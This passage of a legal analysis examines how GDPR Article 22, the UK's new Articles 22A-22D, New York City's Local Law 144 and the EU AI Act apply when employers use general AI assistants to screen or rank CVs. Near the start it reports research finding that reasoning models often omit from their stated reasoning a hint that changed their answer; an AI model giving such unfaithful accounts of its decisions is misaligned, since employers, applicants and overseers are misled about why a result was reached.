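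The Court held that the controller must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step meets this standard. It may be enough to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result. A controller that claims the information contains trade secrets must disclose it to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the competing interests.

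These requirements help employers that use general assistants in one respect, because the Court does not ask them to give a rejected applicant a readable account of the billions of numbers inside a language model, which nobody could do. But the explanation must describe what actually happened, and the reasons an assistant gives may be fluent without being an accurate account of the decision.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested how far such explanations can be trusted in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They inserted hints into multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Both models date from early 2025, and answering quiz questions differs from screening CVs. But a model that can omit a hint that changed its answer can also omit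 a surname or university that lowered a candidate's score. An employer that forwards the assistant's stated reasons without checking them therefore probably does not meet the standard.

The employer could explain its decision better by testing how the assistant behaves. Suppose an applicant scored 61 and the cut-off was 70. The employer can add the missing driving licence to a copy of her CV and have the assistant score both versions ten times. If the original scores between 59 and 63 and the altered copy between 72 and 76, the employer can truthfully tell her that the licence would have made the difference. This is close to the kind of explanation that the Court suggested. The test works only if the employer has kept the CV, the prompt and the job advertisement, and if the provider still offers the same version of the model, which it may not if the applicant asks months later.

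Planning the explanation in advance is easier. The employer could set five criteria, allot 20 points to each and have the assistant score them separately. It could then tell the applicant that she lost 20 points for the licence and 15 for experience, and that it rejected everyone who scored below 70. This accurately describes the procedure but doesn't explain why the assistant gave her 5 points for experience and not 10. The Court of Justice has not yet ruled on whether such an explanation is enough when a language model does the scoring.

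Authorities enforce the duty to explain automated decisions. In September 2025, Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000. The company had automatically rejected several customers' credit card applications despite their good credit, and had not adequately explained the refusals when they asked.

### The proposal to change Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. Its version of Article 22 dropped the language of a right and instead allowed a significant decision to rest solely on automated processing only where one of the three exceptions applies. Because of the words "only where", this version excludes as much as the present prohibition does, although it sounds more permissive.

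The change to the contract exception was more important. The Commission wanted an automated decision to be able to count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft*, an analysis by a network of European digital rights groups, warned that this could make automated decisions involving contracts easier to justify. In the example of the forty CVs, the best answer to an employer that claims necessity is currently that the manager could have read them herself, but under the Commission's wording that would no longer be enough.

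The proposal then went to the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments negotiate. The Council presidency's first draft, *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), appeared on 20 February. It deleted the amendment and would have left Article 22 unchanged, as EDRi noted with approval.

The deletion lasted two months. According to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note of 17 April, the presidency put an amendment back at the request of several governments. This version restored the right not to be subject to automated decisions and kept the GDPR's three exceptions unchanged. The Commission's point about contracts remained only in recital 38.

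In the full draft of 21 May, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), that recital explains that a controller may automate a decision even though a person could also have made it. If several automated methods are equally effective, the controller should choose the least intrusive. An employer would then compare automated methods with each other and no longer have to compare them with review by a manager. A court could still read "necessary" more strictly, because the recital would not bind it, but employers would have a better argument than they have now. The next draft left both the article and the recital unchanged, according to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a presidency note of 11 June.

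Two other changes in the Council's drafts affect pasted CVs. The first would create an exception for sensitive data that end up in AI systems incidentally. In May the Council specified that this exception would not cover sensitive data collected through prompts, and in June it replaced the reference to prompts with wording about acquiring or providing data. A manager who pastes in an applicant's medical history should therefore not count on the exception. The second would relax the duty to tell people how their data are used in some simple, low-risk relationships, such as a craftsman's with his clients, but Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reported that this would not extend to employment.

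The governments agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026), a report for the German news site netzpolitik.org. That report and White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* concentrate on the definition of personal data, AI training and cookies, and neither mentions Article 22. The June wording probably survived, but these reports do not confirm it.

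The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* states that Parliament decides on an equal footing with the Council. Parliament has not yet adopted a position, but Rudl reports that it should do so in February 2027. The two institutions can negotiate a final text only after that. Until a final text takes effect, the present Article 22 applies, including the Court's reading of it as a prohibition.

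### The UK's replacement

The UK kept the GDPR in its own law when it left the EU, but has since gone further than either the Commission or the Council proposes. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026.

Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement. Anyone assessing that involvement must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. A recruiter who follows a profiling score therefore has to do more to show meaningful involvement than one who uses software to look up a qualification. Article 22B restricts decisions that use sensitive data, and Article 22C sets out the safeguards for automated decisions in general. Under Article 22D, ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement or a significant effect,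 so these definitions can change without a new Act.

| | GDPR today | Council's June 2026 draft | UK since 5 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solely automated significant decision, no sensitive data | Forbidden unless an exception applies | Forbidden unless an exception applies | Allowed with safeguards |
| A person could have made the decision | Weakens a claim that automation was necessary for a contract | Does not rule out such a claim | No bar to automation |
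| Decision uses sensitive data | Needs explicit consent or a substantial public interest based in law | Same | Needs explicit consent, or a substantial public interest together with contractual necessity or legal authority |
| Safeguards | Human intervention, a chance to comment and a right to contest | Same | The same three, plus information about the decision |

A British employer still needs a lawful basis for processing the CVs, often its legitimate interests. It cannot base a solely automated significant decision on the Act's new "recognised legitimate interests", a list of purposes such as crime prevention.

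The main difference is that the UK lets the employer make the decision and relies on the applicant to use the safeguards, while in the EU an employer without an exception breaks the law by making it, even if no applicant ever finds out. The duty to inform applicants is therefore especially important among the UK's four safeguards. The ICO's finding that jobseekers do not always know how employers use AI is a poor sign for the new system.

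British employers may overlook the stricter rule on sensitive data, which applies even if a decision rests only partly on such data. Suppose a manager has an AI assistant reject thirty-five of forty applicants without reading their applications, and the assistant marks one of them down for a two-year gap that her CV attributes to illness. That rejection probably rested partly on health data, so the employer would need to have her explicit consent or meet another condition in Article 22B, even if the ordinary safeguards are enough for the other thirty-four.

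British courts may take the SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet judgments into account but do not have to follow them, because the Court of Justice delivered both after the UK had left the EU's legal system. A recruitment agency in Manchester that sends an assistant's scores to its clients therefore can't be sure whether a British court would treat the scoring as a decision. If it also recruits for a client in Dublin, it has to plan for the stricter EU rule there.

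## New York City's Local Law 144 and tools that substantially assist hiring

Under New York City's Local Law 144, an employer that screens applicants with an automated employment decision tool (AEDT) needs an audit and advance notice even if a person makes the final decision with care. This is because the law regulates the tool, while Article 22 of the GDPR concerns the decision and whether a person really took part in it.

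The City Council passed the law in November 2021. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it on 5 July 2023, after two rounds of public comment on the department's rules. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded to the law, no other jurisdiction had yet required bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems.

### The statute and the narrower rule

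New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* defines an automated employment decision tool (AEDT) as a computational process, derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI, that issues "simplified output", such as a score, classification or recommendation. A tool counts only if the employer uses this output to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" when screening candidates for a job or employees for promotion in the city. The statute excludes tools such as spreadsheets, calculators and junk email filters.

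"Substantially assist" could mean almost anything, so the agency defined it. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits the phrase "substantially assist or replace" to three situations:

1. The employer relies solely on the simplified output and considers nothing else.
2. The output is one of several criteria and carries more weight than any other.
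3. The employer uses the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including a person's judgement.

Lawyers writing in the National Law Review concluded that the law probably covers a tool only if its output is the only factor or the most significant one. In ordinary English, a tool can assist substantially while being only the second most important factor. The research organisation Data & Society (2023) objected to the narrow definition in the draft rules and warned that such details would "dramatically blunt" the law, but the agency kept the definition.

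### Testing the forty CVs

If the manager with forty CVs works in New York and asks a general assistant to rank them, is the assistant an automated employment decision tool (AEDT)?

The rule defines machine learning and related techniques as those that generate a prediction or classification, and for which a computer at least partly identifies the inputs and their relative importance to improve accuracy. An assessment of a candidate's fit counts as a prediction, so the ranking meets the first requirement. The employer's lawyer could argue that it doesn't meet the second, because the provider trained the model to answer all kinds of questions and nobody adjusted it to predict success in this job. This argument would probably fail, because a computer did set the model's parameters, and the model determines which details in a CV matter unless the manager specifies them.

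A ranked list is clearly simplified output, since one of the rule's examples is a list of candidates ranked by how well their cover letters match the job description, which is nearly what the manager asked for. "The best five" is a recommendation, which the rule also names. Smaller requests are harder to classify. Converting a CV from a PDF or transcribing an interview does not produce simplified output, but categorising a CV by keywords does. A table of degrees and dates is therefore probably outside the definition, while a column marking who has "enough management experience" is probably inside it. The rule does not mention prose summaries. A neutral summary may fall outside the definition, but one that calls an applicant "a strong match" contains an assessment of fit.

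The remaining element depends on what the manager does with the list.

| What the manager does with the ranking | Is the assistant an AEDT? |
|---|---|
| Invites the top five and rejects the rest unread | Yes, because she relies on it solely |
| Reads every CV but gives the ranking the most weight | Yes, because no other criterion counts for more |
| Prefers applicant 12, then drops her because she ranked 31st | Yes, because the ranking overrules her own conclusion |
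| Reads every CV and treats the ranking as a minor factor | No, unless it overrules another conclusion |
| Chooses five herself, then looks at the ranking and changes nothing | Probably not |

The second row covers more than Article 22 does, because she may still need an audit even if she reads every CV carefully and makes up her own mind.

The test of greatest weight is hard to apply because the rule doesn't specify how to divide up criteria, and managers rarely assign percentages to them. Suppose the assistant's ranking counts for 30% of a manager's judgement, her own reading of the CV for 25%, the cover letter for 25% and a work sample for 20%. The law applies because the ranking has more weight than any other criterion, even though it has less than a third of the total. If she treats the CV and the letter as a single criterion, that criterion has 50% and the law does not apply, although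 her thinking hasn't changed.

*Null Compliance* describes the same weakness at the level of organisations. Two employers using identical models can have different legal duties because they describe their internal processes differently. An assistant asked for a ranking faces a harder problem, because it has to answer before the manager has given the ranking any weight.

As under Article 22, interviewing the five finalists thoroughly does not exempt the earlier screening. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), confirms that screening at any point in the hiring process counts under the law.

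### What the employer must do before using the tool

An independent auditor must have tested the tool within the year before the employer uses it. The auditor must not have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The employer must then publish a summary of the results and the date it began using the tool on its website, and keep both there for at least six months after the last use.

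Employers must notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using an automated employment decision tool on them. The notice must state that the tool will assess them, list the qualifications and characteristics it will consider, and explain how to request an alternative selection process or an accommodation, such as for a disability. But the rule expressly does not require employers to provide an alternative process, so they may refuse a request from an applicant who simply prefers a human reader.

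Even with an audited assistant, a manager who hasn't notified candidates has to wait ten business days before using it to screen their CVs. Her employer could avoid the delay with a permanent notice on its website, which doesn't have to refer to a specific vacancy. The bigger obstacle is that the notice must list the criteria the assistant will use. If she types only "pick the best five", the assistant chooses the criteria, and nobody could have listed them accurately in advance. She would have to settle the criteria before the notice is posted and put them in the prompt, which would probably also improve the screening.

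The civil penalty is at most $500 for a first violation and for each additional violation on the same day, and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation. *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, but notes that the law is unclear about whether violations multiply by system, applicant or job posting. If the city counted a missing notice to each of forty resident applicants as a separate violation, and added one for a day of unaudited use, the penalties for a first day of violations could reach $20,500 (41 × $500).

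The vendor has none of these duties. According to the FAQ, the employer must ensure that an audit took place, though a vendor may commission one for its customers to rely on.

### The impact ratio

The audit's main result is the impact ratio, which compares how often a tool favours different groups. If the tool selects candidates, the auditor calculates:

selection rate = number selected in the group ÷ number of applicants in the group

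impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group

Suppose an employer's tool selects 40 of 100 men and 24 of 80 women, which gives selection rates of 0.40 and 0.30. Each group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest group's rate, so the ratio is 1 for men and 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75 for women. The women's ratio is below regulators' usual threshold of 0.8. But with only 180 applicants, a tool that favoured neither group would produce a gap at least this large about one time in six, so the result is a reason to investigate but weak evidence of discrimination by itself.

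If the tool gives scores, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample. A group's scoring rate is the share of its members who scored above that median, and its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest group's rate. If 56 of 100 men and 34 of 80 women score above the median, the rates are 0.56 and 0.425, and the impact ratio for women is 0.76.

Using the median makes different scales comparable but hides differences among the highest scores. If the manager's forty applicants are twenty men and twenty women, and ten of each score above the median, the ratio is a perfect 1. Yet all five of the highest scores could belong to men, and she interviews only five people. Ties are also a problem, because if the assistant gives a quarter of the applicants the same round score and that score is the median, none of them counts as scoring above it.

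Auditors must calculate the ratios separately for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for the two combined. The combined ratios can show a disadvantage that the separate ones miss. In one of the agency's worked examples, the ratio for women is 0.979 and the lowest ratio for any racial or ethnic group is 0.84, but the ratio for Native American women is 0.789. The tool selected seven of the 17 Native American women who applied, and one more selection would have raised their ratio well above 0.8. Auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. The required calculation doesn't cover age or disability, so an audit could miss a prompt that marks down everyone close to retirement.

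The law also sets no minimum impact ratio that a tool must meet. In another of the agency's examples, a tool that scores "culture fit" has a ratio of 0.33 for Asian women. An employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144. The FAQ confirms that the law requires no specific action after a bad result, but warns that discrimination law still applies.

### Why the audit suits a general assistant badly

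All of this assumes a stable product that treats many applicants in the same way, and a chat assistant is not one.

Neither the statute nor the rule specifies when a change turns one tool into another. It is more sensible to treat the model and the prompt together as the tool, because the rule's definition of machine learning depends on the inputs and their relative importance, and the prompt changes both. If the model alone were the tool, an audit of one prompt would cover every other prompt, including "pick people who'd fit in with our young team", which would make the audit nearly worthless. But if the prompt is part of the tool, each new prompt is in effect a new tool that needs its own audit, even when a manager is only rewording her request after an unsatisfying first answer.

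An audit is valid for a year, and in that time the provider may also replace the assistant's model several times, perhaps without the employer noticing. A strict reading of the law would require a new audit after every replacement that alters the results. Under a more lenient reading, an employer could rely for months on test results from a model that has since been replaced.

The audit must generally use historical data, which comes from an employer's actual use of the tool to assess candidates. A manager's improvised chat with an assistant produces little of this data. The manager usually doesn't know the applicants' race or ethnicity either, and the FAQ forbids auditors to use inferred demographic data, such as guesses based on names.

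Her forty applicants would be too few in any case. The agency's tables have fourteen categories that combine sex with race or ethnicity. Five selected applicants can belong to at most five of these, so at least nine categories would have either no applicants or an impact ratio of zero, even if the assistant was fair.

The rules offer two options when historical data is lacking. The first is to rely on an audit based on other employers' historical data. An employer that has never used the tool may do this freely, but one that has used it must also give the auditor its own data. The second is to use test data, which is allowed if there is not enough historical data for a statistically significant result. The agency has set no requirements for test data and no threshold for significance, leaving both to the auditor. The published summary must explain why the audit did not use historical data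 and how the auditor obtained the test data. In one of the rule's examples, an employer may no longer rely on test data once it has three years of statistically significant data.

An auditor can use test data to check a general assistant, at least if the employer is organised. The employer could fix one prompt with stated criteria and one version of the model, and forbid managers to change either. The auditor could then write 1,400 fictional CVs, a hundred for each combined category, run them through the assistant and publish the ratios. This might be worthwhile for a firm that hires hundreds of people a year through the same prompt, but reading the CVs is less work when there is one vacancy with forty applicants.

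Such an audit could also mislead. If the auditor gives every group equally good CVs and varies only the names, an assistant that ignores names will get ratios close to 1. But real applicants also differ in career breaks, colleges and job titles, and a tool can disadvantage a group without using names at all, as the pymetrics records showed. Since the agency has set no standard for test data, an audit that varies only names would appear to satisfy the law, as would one that includes these other differences.

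### Eighteen audits among 391 employers

For *Null Compliance*, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023, a few months after enforcement began. They searched as diligent jobseekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. After checking the results and asking employers for corrections, the researchers counted 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

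The students found no published audit for about 95% of employers, but nobody can know from this how many were breaking the law. An employer in this group may not use an AEDT, or may use one without having heard of the law. It may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or still be looking for an auditor. It may have an audit and be withholding it. It may have sent its notices by email, which the students could not see because they did not apply for the jobs. Or it may have put everything on a page that nobody could find. Some of these are violations and others are lawful, but outsiders cannot tell them apart. The study's term for this state of public knowledge is "null compliance".

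The definition of an AEDT is largely responsible, because it lets employers decide for themselves how much weight their tools carry. Of the 26 firms that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used AEDTs elsewhere but not for New York jobs. The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent shops, warehouses or small firms.

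Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, which is suspiciously few. In a companion study, people in the audit industry said that many AEDTs on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Some also said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Employers have a motive to withhold a bad ratio, because posting it could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination, and the fine for withholding it is small by comparison. The published figures are therefore a poor guide to how fair hiring tools are in general.

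### Enforcement

The New York State Comptroller audited the DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the findings in December 2025 as Audit Report 2024-N-6. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the report called the enforcement system ineffective. The DCWP had found one instance of non-compliance among the 32 companies it reviewed, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential instances among the same companies. These are not proven violations, but the gap is too wide to be explained by a few borderline cases. The DCWP had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office about potential violations.

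Complaints were no more effective. 75% of the auditors' test calls to 311, the city's information line, never reached the DCWP. Hoodline (2026), a local news site, reported that the agency received only two complaints about AEDTs. Better call handling would help, but the FAQ asks complainants for the name and type of the tool, and a rejected applicant cannot know that a manager pasted her CV into a chatbot. Reviewing published audits would not reveal this use either, because the employer would have no audit to publish.

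The DCWP accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Its promises included conducting interviews and asking for demonstrations of tools where appropriate. For general assistants, interviews are more promising than demonstrations. Neither DLA Piper nor the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) mentions any fines under the law, though the latter warns employers that quiet enforcement does not mean low risk.

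The rules do not appear to have changed. In August 2026, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) information page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, mentioned no amendment. *Local Law 25 of 2026* requires a study of how AEDTs affect the city's own employees and uses the existing definition unchanged. Hoodline reported on a bill to create an AI oversight office within the DCWP, with an online portal for complaints.

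Enforcement may become stricter without any new rule. The DCWP has more money and staff, and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who came from the Federal Trade Commission. In its November alert, *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects more aggressive investigations and advises companies to inventory their AEDTs. A list of purchased software would miss a manager's personal chatbot account, so employers would also have to ask managers what they use.

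## The EU AI Act's high-risk purposes and general assistants

Article 22 of the GDPR and Local Law 144 both depend on how an employer uses a machine's output, while the EU AI Act's special duties depend on the purpose the provider intends for the system. The provider has to decide this purpose before putting the system on the market, so the duties can apply before any manager uses it.

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and sorts AI systems by risk. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. CV-sorting software and credit scoring belong to the next category, high-risk systems, which are lawful if the provider and the deployer meet certain duties. The Act therefore allows an employer in the EU to rank applicants with AI under those conditions.

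The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (19 May 2026) is the most detailed guide to the high-risk category. It is not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### What providers and deployers of high-risk systems must do

The law firm ADVANT Nctm groups the duties under governance, documentation, transparency, human oversight and monitoring (*The Commission’s New Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, 2026). Most fall on the provider. It must manage the system's risks, use suitable data, write technical documentation and instructions, build in logging, and design the system so that people can oversee it. Before release, it must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets these requirements. For employment, credit and public benefits, the provider does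 this itself, whereas New York requires an independent auditor.

The deployer must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. An employer must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. A deployer that uses such a system to make or help make decisions about people must tell those people, so the forty applicants should learn that a machine ranked them. Public bodies, private companies that provide public services and lenders that score consumers must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before first using the system, but this duty doesn't apply to most private employers.

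Breaches can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026).

### Classification step by step

Four questions determine whether a system is high-risk because of its use:

1. What is its intended purpose?
2. Does Annex III of the Act list that purpose?
3. If so, does one of the four exemptions in Article 6(3) apply?
4. If one applies, does the system profile people? Profiling cancels the exemption.

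Article 3(12) defines the intended purpose as the use, including its context and conditions, that the provider specifies in its instructions, promotional materials, statements and technical documentation. The Act distinguishes this from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", a predictable use outside the intended purpose.

Annex III gives an exhaustive list of high-risk uses in eight areas. Point 4, on employment, covers systems for recruiting or selecting people, in particular for placing targeted job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates. It also covers systems for making decisions about existing staff, such as promotion and dismissal, and for monitoring or evaluating their performance. Point 5(b) covers systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit scores, except those used to detect financial fraud. Point 5(a) covers systems that public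 authorities, or others acting for them, use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits and services.

A system with one of these purposes can still avoid the high-risk category if it does one of the following:

- **A narrow procedural task**, such as detecting duplicate applications.
- **Improving the result of a completed human activity.** An assistant may polish a promotion report after the manager has settled the ratings, but it may not change the outcome.
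- **Detecting patterns in past decisions, or deviations from them.** An employer could look for inconsistencies in anonymised hiring records. The system must not replace or influence the earlier human assessments without proper human review.
- **A preparatory task**, such as indexing files before someone assesses them.

The Commission wants these exemptions read narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. They all cover systems that do not materially influence the outcome. A system that ranks applicants, or even one that only labels documents "useful" or "less useful", does more than a narrow procedural task. Providers judge for themselves whether an exemption applies, but they must document their reasoning before release and register the system in an EU database. Regulators can reclassify a system and can fine a provider that misclassified it to escape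 the rules.

A system that profiles people loses the exemption, whatever else it does. The Commission says that sorting people by age, sex or height is not necessarily profiling, because profiling requires evaluating a person through some prediction, assessment or judgement. A provider could easily overlook profiling of people other than applicants. In one of the Commission's examples, a tool looks for deviations from a company's earlier recruitment decisions, which might be exempt on its own, but it also evaluates the recruiters who conduct the interviews. It therefore profiles the recruiters and loses the exemption, even if it never evaluates an applicant.

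Few judgements by a general assistant would qualify for an exemption from the high-risk rules. Scoring a CV 72 out of 100 is profiling, so a provider could not exempt a scoring function by describing it as preparation for the recruiter's own assessment.

### Ranking CVs and organising them

Many of the Commission's examples concern tasks that people give to general assistants. Read in pairs, they show where the boundary lies.

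| High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|
| Comparing CVs with a job description and listing the "top 5 candidates" | Organising information from CVs in a database that recruiters can search |
| Working out which qualifications a job requires | Writing a job description from tasks and qualifications a recruiter has chosen |
| Checking applicants' backgrounds and giving each a risk score | Confirming an applicant's professional accreditation in an official register |
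| Answering a benefits officer's legal questions about a particular person's application | Giving the officer facts, such as the applicant's age |
| Ranking candidates for an employment agency | Helping a candidate tailor her own CV to a vacancy |

The "top 5" example is almost exactly what the manager with forty CVs asked for. The recruiters in the example may override the ranking, but it is still a primary input to their decisions, which is enough to make the system high-risk.

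The manager's use would still be high-risk if she set the criteria herself. In another example, recruiters specify the years of experience and technical skills they want, and a tool searches online profiles and CV databases for matches. The Commission treats this as high-risk because the tool filters people. The Act therefore has no direct equivalent to the ICO's view that a system enforcing a fixed yes-or-no rule makes no "decision", although it would not cover a simple filter that involves no AI.

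The Commission counts qualitative judgements as evaluation, so an assistant's answer can be evaluation whether it is in numbers or prose. Sorting degrees into standard categories is not evaluation, as long as the categories imply no judgement.

Of the examples, the two benefits chatbots are closest to a general assistant, because an official types questions and reads answers. If the official asks whether a claimant meets the residence condition, the answer materially influences the decision, so a chatbot for that purpose is high-risk. If she asks how old the claimant is, the chatbot only retrieves a fact, and it is exempt as long as she has to review the output. In another example, a system that points officials to the relevant legal provisions without analysing the case may count as preparatory. A general assistant could give all three kinds of answer within a minute, and the official might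 not notice the change from one to another.

Help for a job candidate is outside Annex III, so the provider does not have to document an exemption. The Commission reasons that the candidate starts and controls the use, the employer has no control over it, and only the candidate receives the advice. The same applies to a system that ranks vacancies for a jobseeker, or one that explains to a borrower a loan application form and how her answers may affect approval. These may well be the most common requests about jobs and credit, and a provider that excluded all requests about CVs or loans would deny help to the people the Act is meant to protect.

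After hiring, a system for evaluating performance is also high-risk, even if the evaluation does not affect pay or any other contractual term. A manager who pastes six months of notes into a general assistant and asks for an appraisal rating is therefore using it for a listed purpose. Dividing up office space or lunch breaks within a shift is too minor to count as a listed purpose. Feedback on voluntary training does not count either if only the employee sees it.

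### Human involvement and combined tasks

Under paragraph 70 of the draft, human involvement does not take a system out of the high-risk category, although it is an important defence under other laws. Human involvement does not change a system's purpose, so it does not affect whether that purpose is on the list. A system that ranks applicants is equally high-risk whether its user carefully reads every CV or none. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so that oversight cannot also be a reason to exempt them.

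The next paragraph qualifies this by allowing a provider to cite human involvement as evidence that a system's task is narrow or preparatory, though requiring a person to be involved does not by itself exempt the system. The Commission would exempt a tool that summarises medical reports for a benefits officer, since the officer has to review the relevant information before deciding. A recruiter described the same kind of tool to Surati and colleagues, but without the review, saying that people very rarely return to the interview transcript. DLA Piper notes that regulators may need to look at how organisations use a system to judge its influence. But the provider has to classify the system before release, when it can only guess whether users will read the originals.

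Under paragraph 75, providers cannot avoid the high-risk category by splitting a system into harmless parts. For example, a recruitment agent (an AI system that carries out a series of actions by itself) might have one component that extracts data from CVs, another that compares the data with the job advertisement, and a third that arranges interviews. The extraction and scheduling components might be exempt on their own, but if all three work together to select applicants, the Commission would assess them as a single high-risk system. The Commission expressly includes agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. A component stays exempt only if it is genuinely separable and does not feed outputs that materially influence individual cases.

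Paragraph 75 does not clearly cover a manager who splits the task herself. She could ask an assistant to list each applicant's degrees, then add years of experience, then mark gaps, and finally sort the table by experience. She does not ask for a ranking of candidates in any single message, but the final table is one. Paragraph 75 concerns how someone has configured a system, and it is doubtful that four chat messages amount to a configuration. The paragraph would be easier to apply to an employer that saved the four steps as a workflow for all its managers.

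### Who decides what a general assistant is for

These examples mostly concern systems with a definite purpose, but providers often advertise general assistants for almost any task. Under paragraph 12 of the draft, if a provider's materials present a system as broadly applicable and do not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose "will be deemed to also encompass high-risk use cases". The Commission adds that this holds particularly where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable, and ranking CVs with a chatbot is both.

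To keep a general assistant out of the high-risk category, a provider has to set limits on its use that are clear, concrete and consistent across everything it publishes, including its usage policy. If the terms of service prohibit use in hiring but the website shows a recruiter shortlisting applicants with the assistant, the system is still high-risk.

DLA Piper argues instead that the user defines a general-purpose system's intended purpose by choosing what to do with it, and may take on the provider's duties. The firm thinks the draft largely confirms this, but concedes that paragraph 12 in effect creates a presumption against broadly marketed systems. Its reading accurately describes how people use assistants but fits the text of the Act less well, because Article 3(12) refers to the use the provider intends, and a user's plans are not information that the provider supplied.

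Paragraph 12 also has a textual weakness. The Act defines a system's intended purpose by the uses its provider has specified, and failing to exclude a use is not quite the same as specifying it. The draft also treats some uses as part of the intended purpose because they are foreseeable, although the Act has a separate category for foreseeable uses outside that purpose. The Commission could reply that a company advertising an assistant for "every task at work" has specified hiring. That is persuasive for such an advertisement, but less so for one that just invites people to ask anything. The Court of Justice would have to decide, and it could reject paragraph 12 and leave the rest of the guidelines in place.

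Under Article 25 of the Act, a deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system, and takes on the provider's duties, if it puts its name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. The third case expressly includes general-purpose systems that were not high-risk before. The legislators therefore assumed that some general assistants would start outside the high-risk category, so it must be possible for a provider to exclude high-risk uses successfully.

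Under paragraph 12 and Article 25, an employer's duties depend on how the provider markets its assistant. If the provider promotes it for all office work, the assistant is high-risk from the start, its developer has the provider's duties, and the employer is only a deployer. If the provider has consistently excluded hiring, the assistant is not high-risk when the employer gets it. An employer that turns it into a screening tool anyway may then become the provider, and would have to document and assess a model it cannot inspect. Article 25 normally requires the original provider to help, but not if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. The employer would then lack the documents it needs to meet its duties.

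A single request may not be enough to change a system's purpose. An HR department that writes standing instructions for the assistant to rank applicants and gives them to twenty managers has fairly clearly created a new purpose. A manager who types one message has arguably just misused the assistant. In that case nobody would owe the high-risk duties for her ranking, because the provider excluded that use and the employer did not change the system's purpose. The Court of Justice read Article 22 of the GDPR broadly in the SCHUFA case to avoid a similar gap, and it might read the AI Act broadly for the same reason.

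In discussing credit scores, the Commission explains that the provider of a system with several purposes should have to show compliance only for the high-risk one, which may limit the consequences of paragraph 12 for providers. An assistant that is high-risk because of credit scoring would not need a conformity assessment for writing poems. But a provider that excluded nothing could face such an assessment for every listed use its assistant can perform, from marking exams to evaluating evidence in criminal cases. It would therefore have a strong reason either to exclude most of these uses properly or to build separate products for the few it wants to sell.

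### Whether the assistant's own behaviour counts

A provider could also train its assistant to decline requests to rank applicants. Paragraph 12 lists instructions, contracts, terms, usage policies, marketing and technical documentation as the places where a provider describes its system's use. It does not mention how the system responds to requests.

There are two arguments for taking the assistant's refusals into account. The first is that the definition in Article 3(12) includes the provider's statements, and a refusal explaining that the assistant is not for selecting job applicants could arguably count as one, because the provider trained the assistant to give it. This argument is strained, since the assistant may word its next answer differently. The stronger argument is that paragraph 12 applies particularly where high-risk uses are feasible given the system's capabilities, and reliable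 refusals make those uses less feasible.

An assistant's behaviour is probably more useful as evidence to a regulator than to a provider. Suppose the terms, the website and the documentation all exclude hiring, but the assistant returns a ranked list whenever a manager pastes in CVs. A regulator could reasonably doubt that the provider meant the exclusion. The Commission already discounts exclusions that a provider's examples or product positioning contradict, and what the product does is at least as informative as an example on a website. The draft does not say this about behaviour, however, and a provider could answer that a manufacturer need not make misuse impossible.

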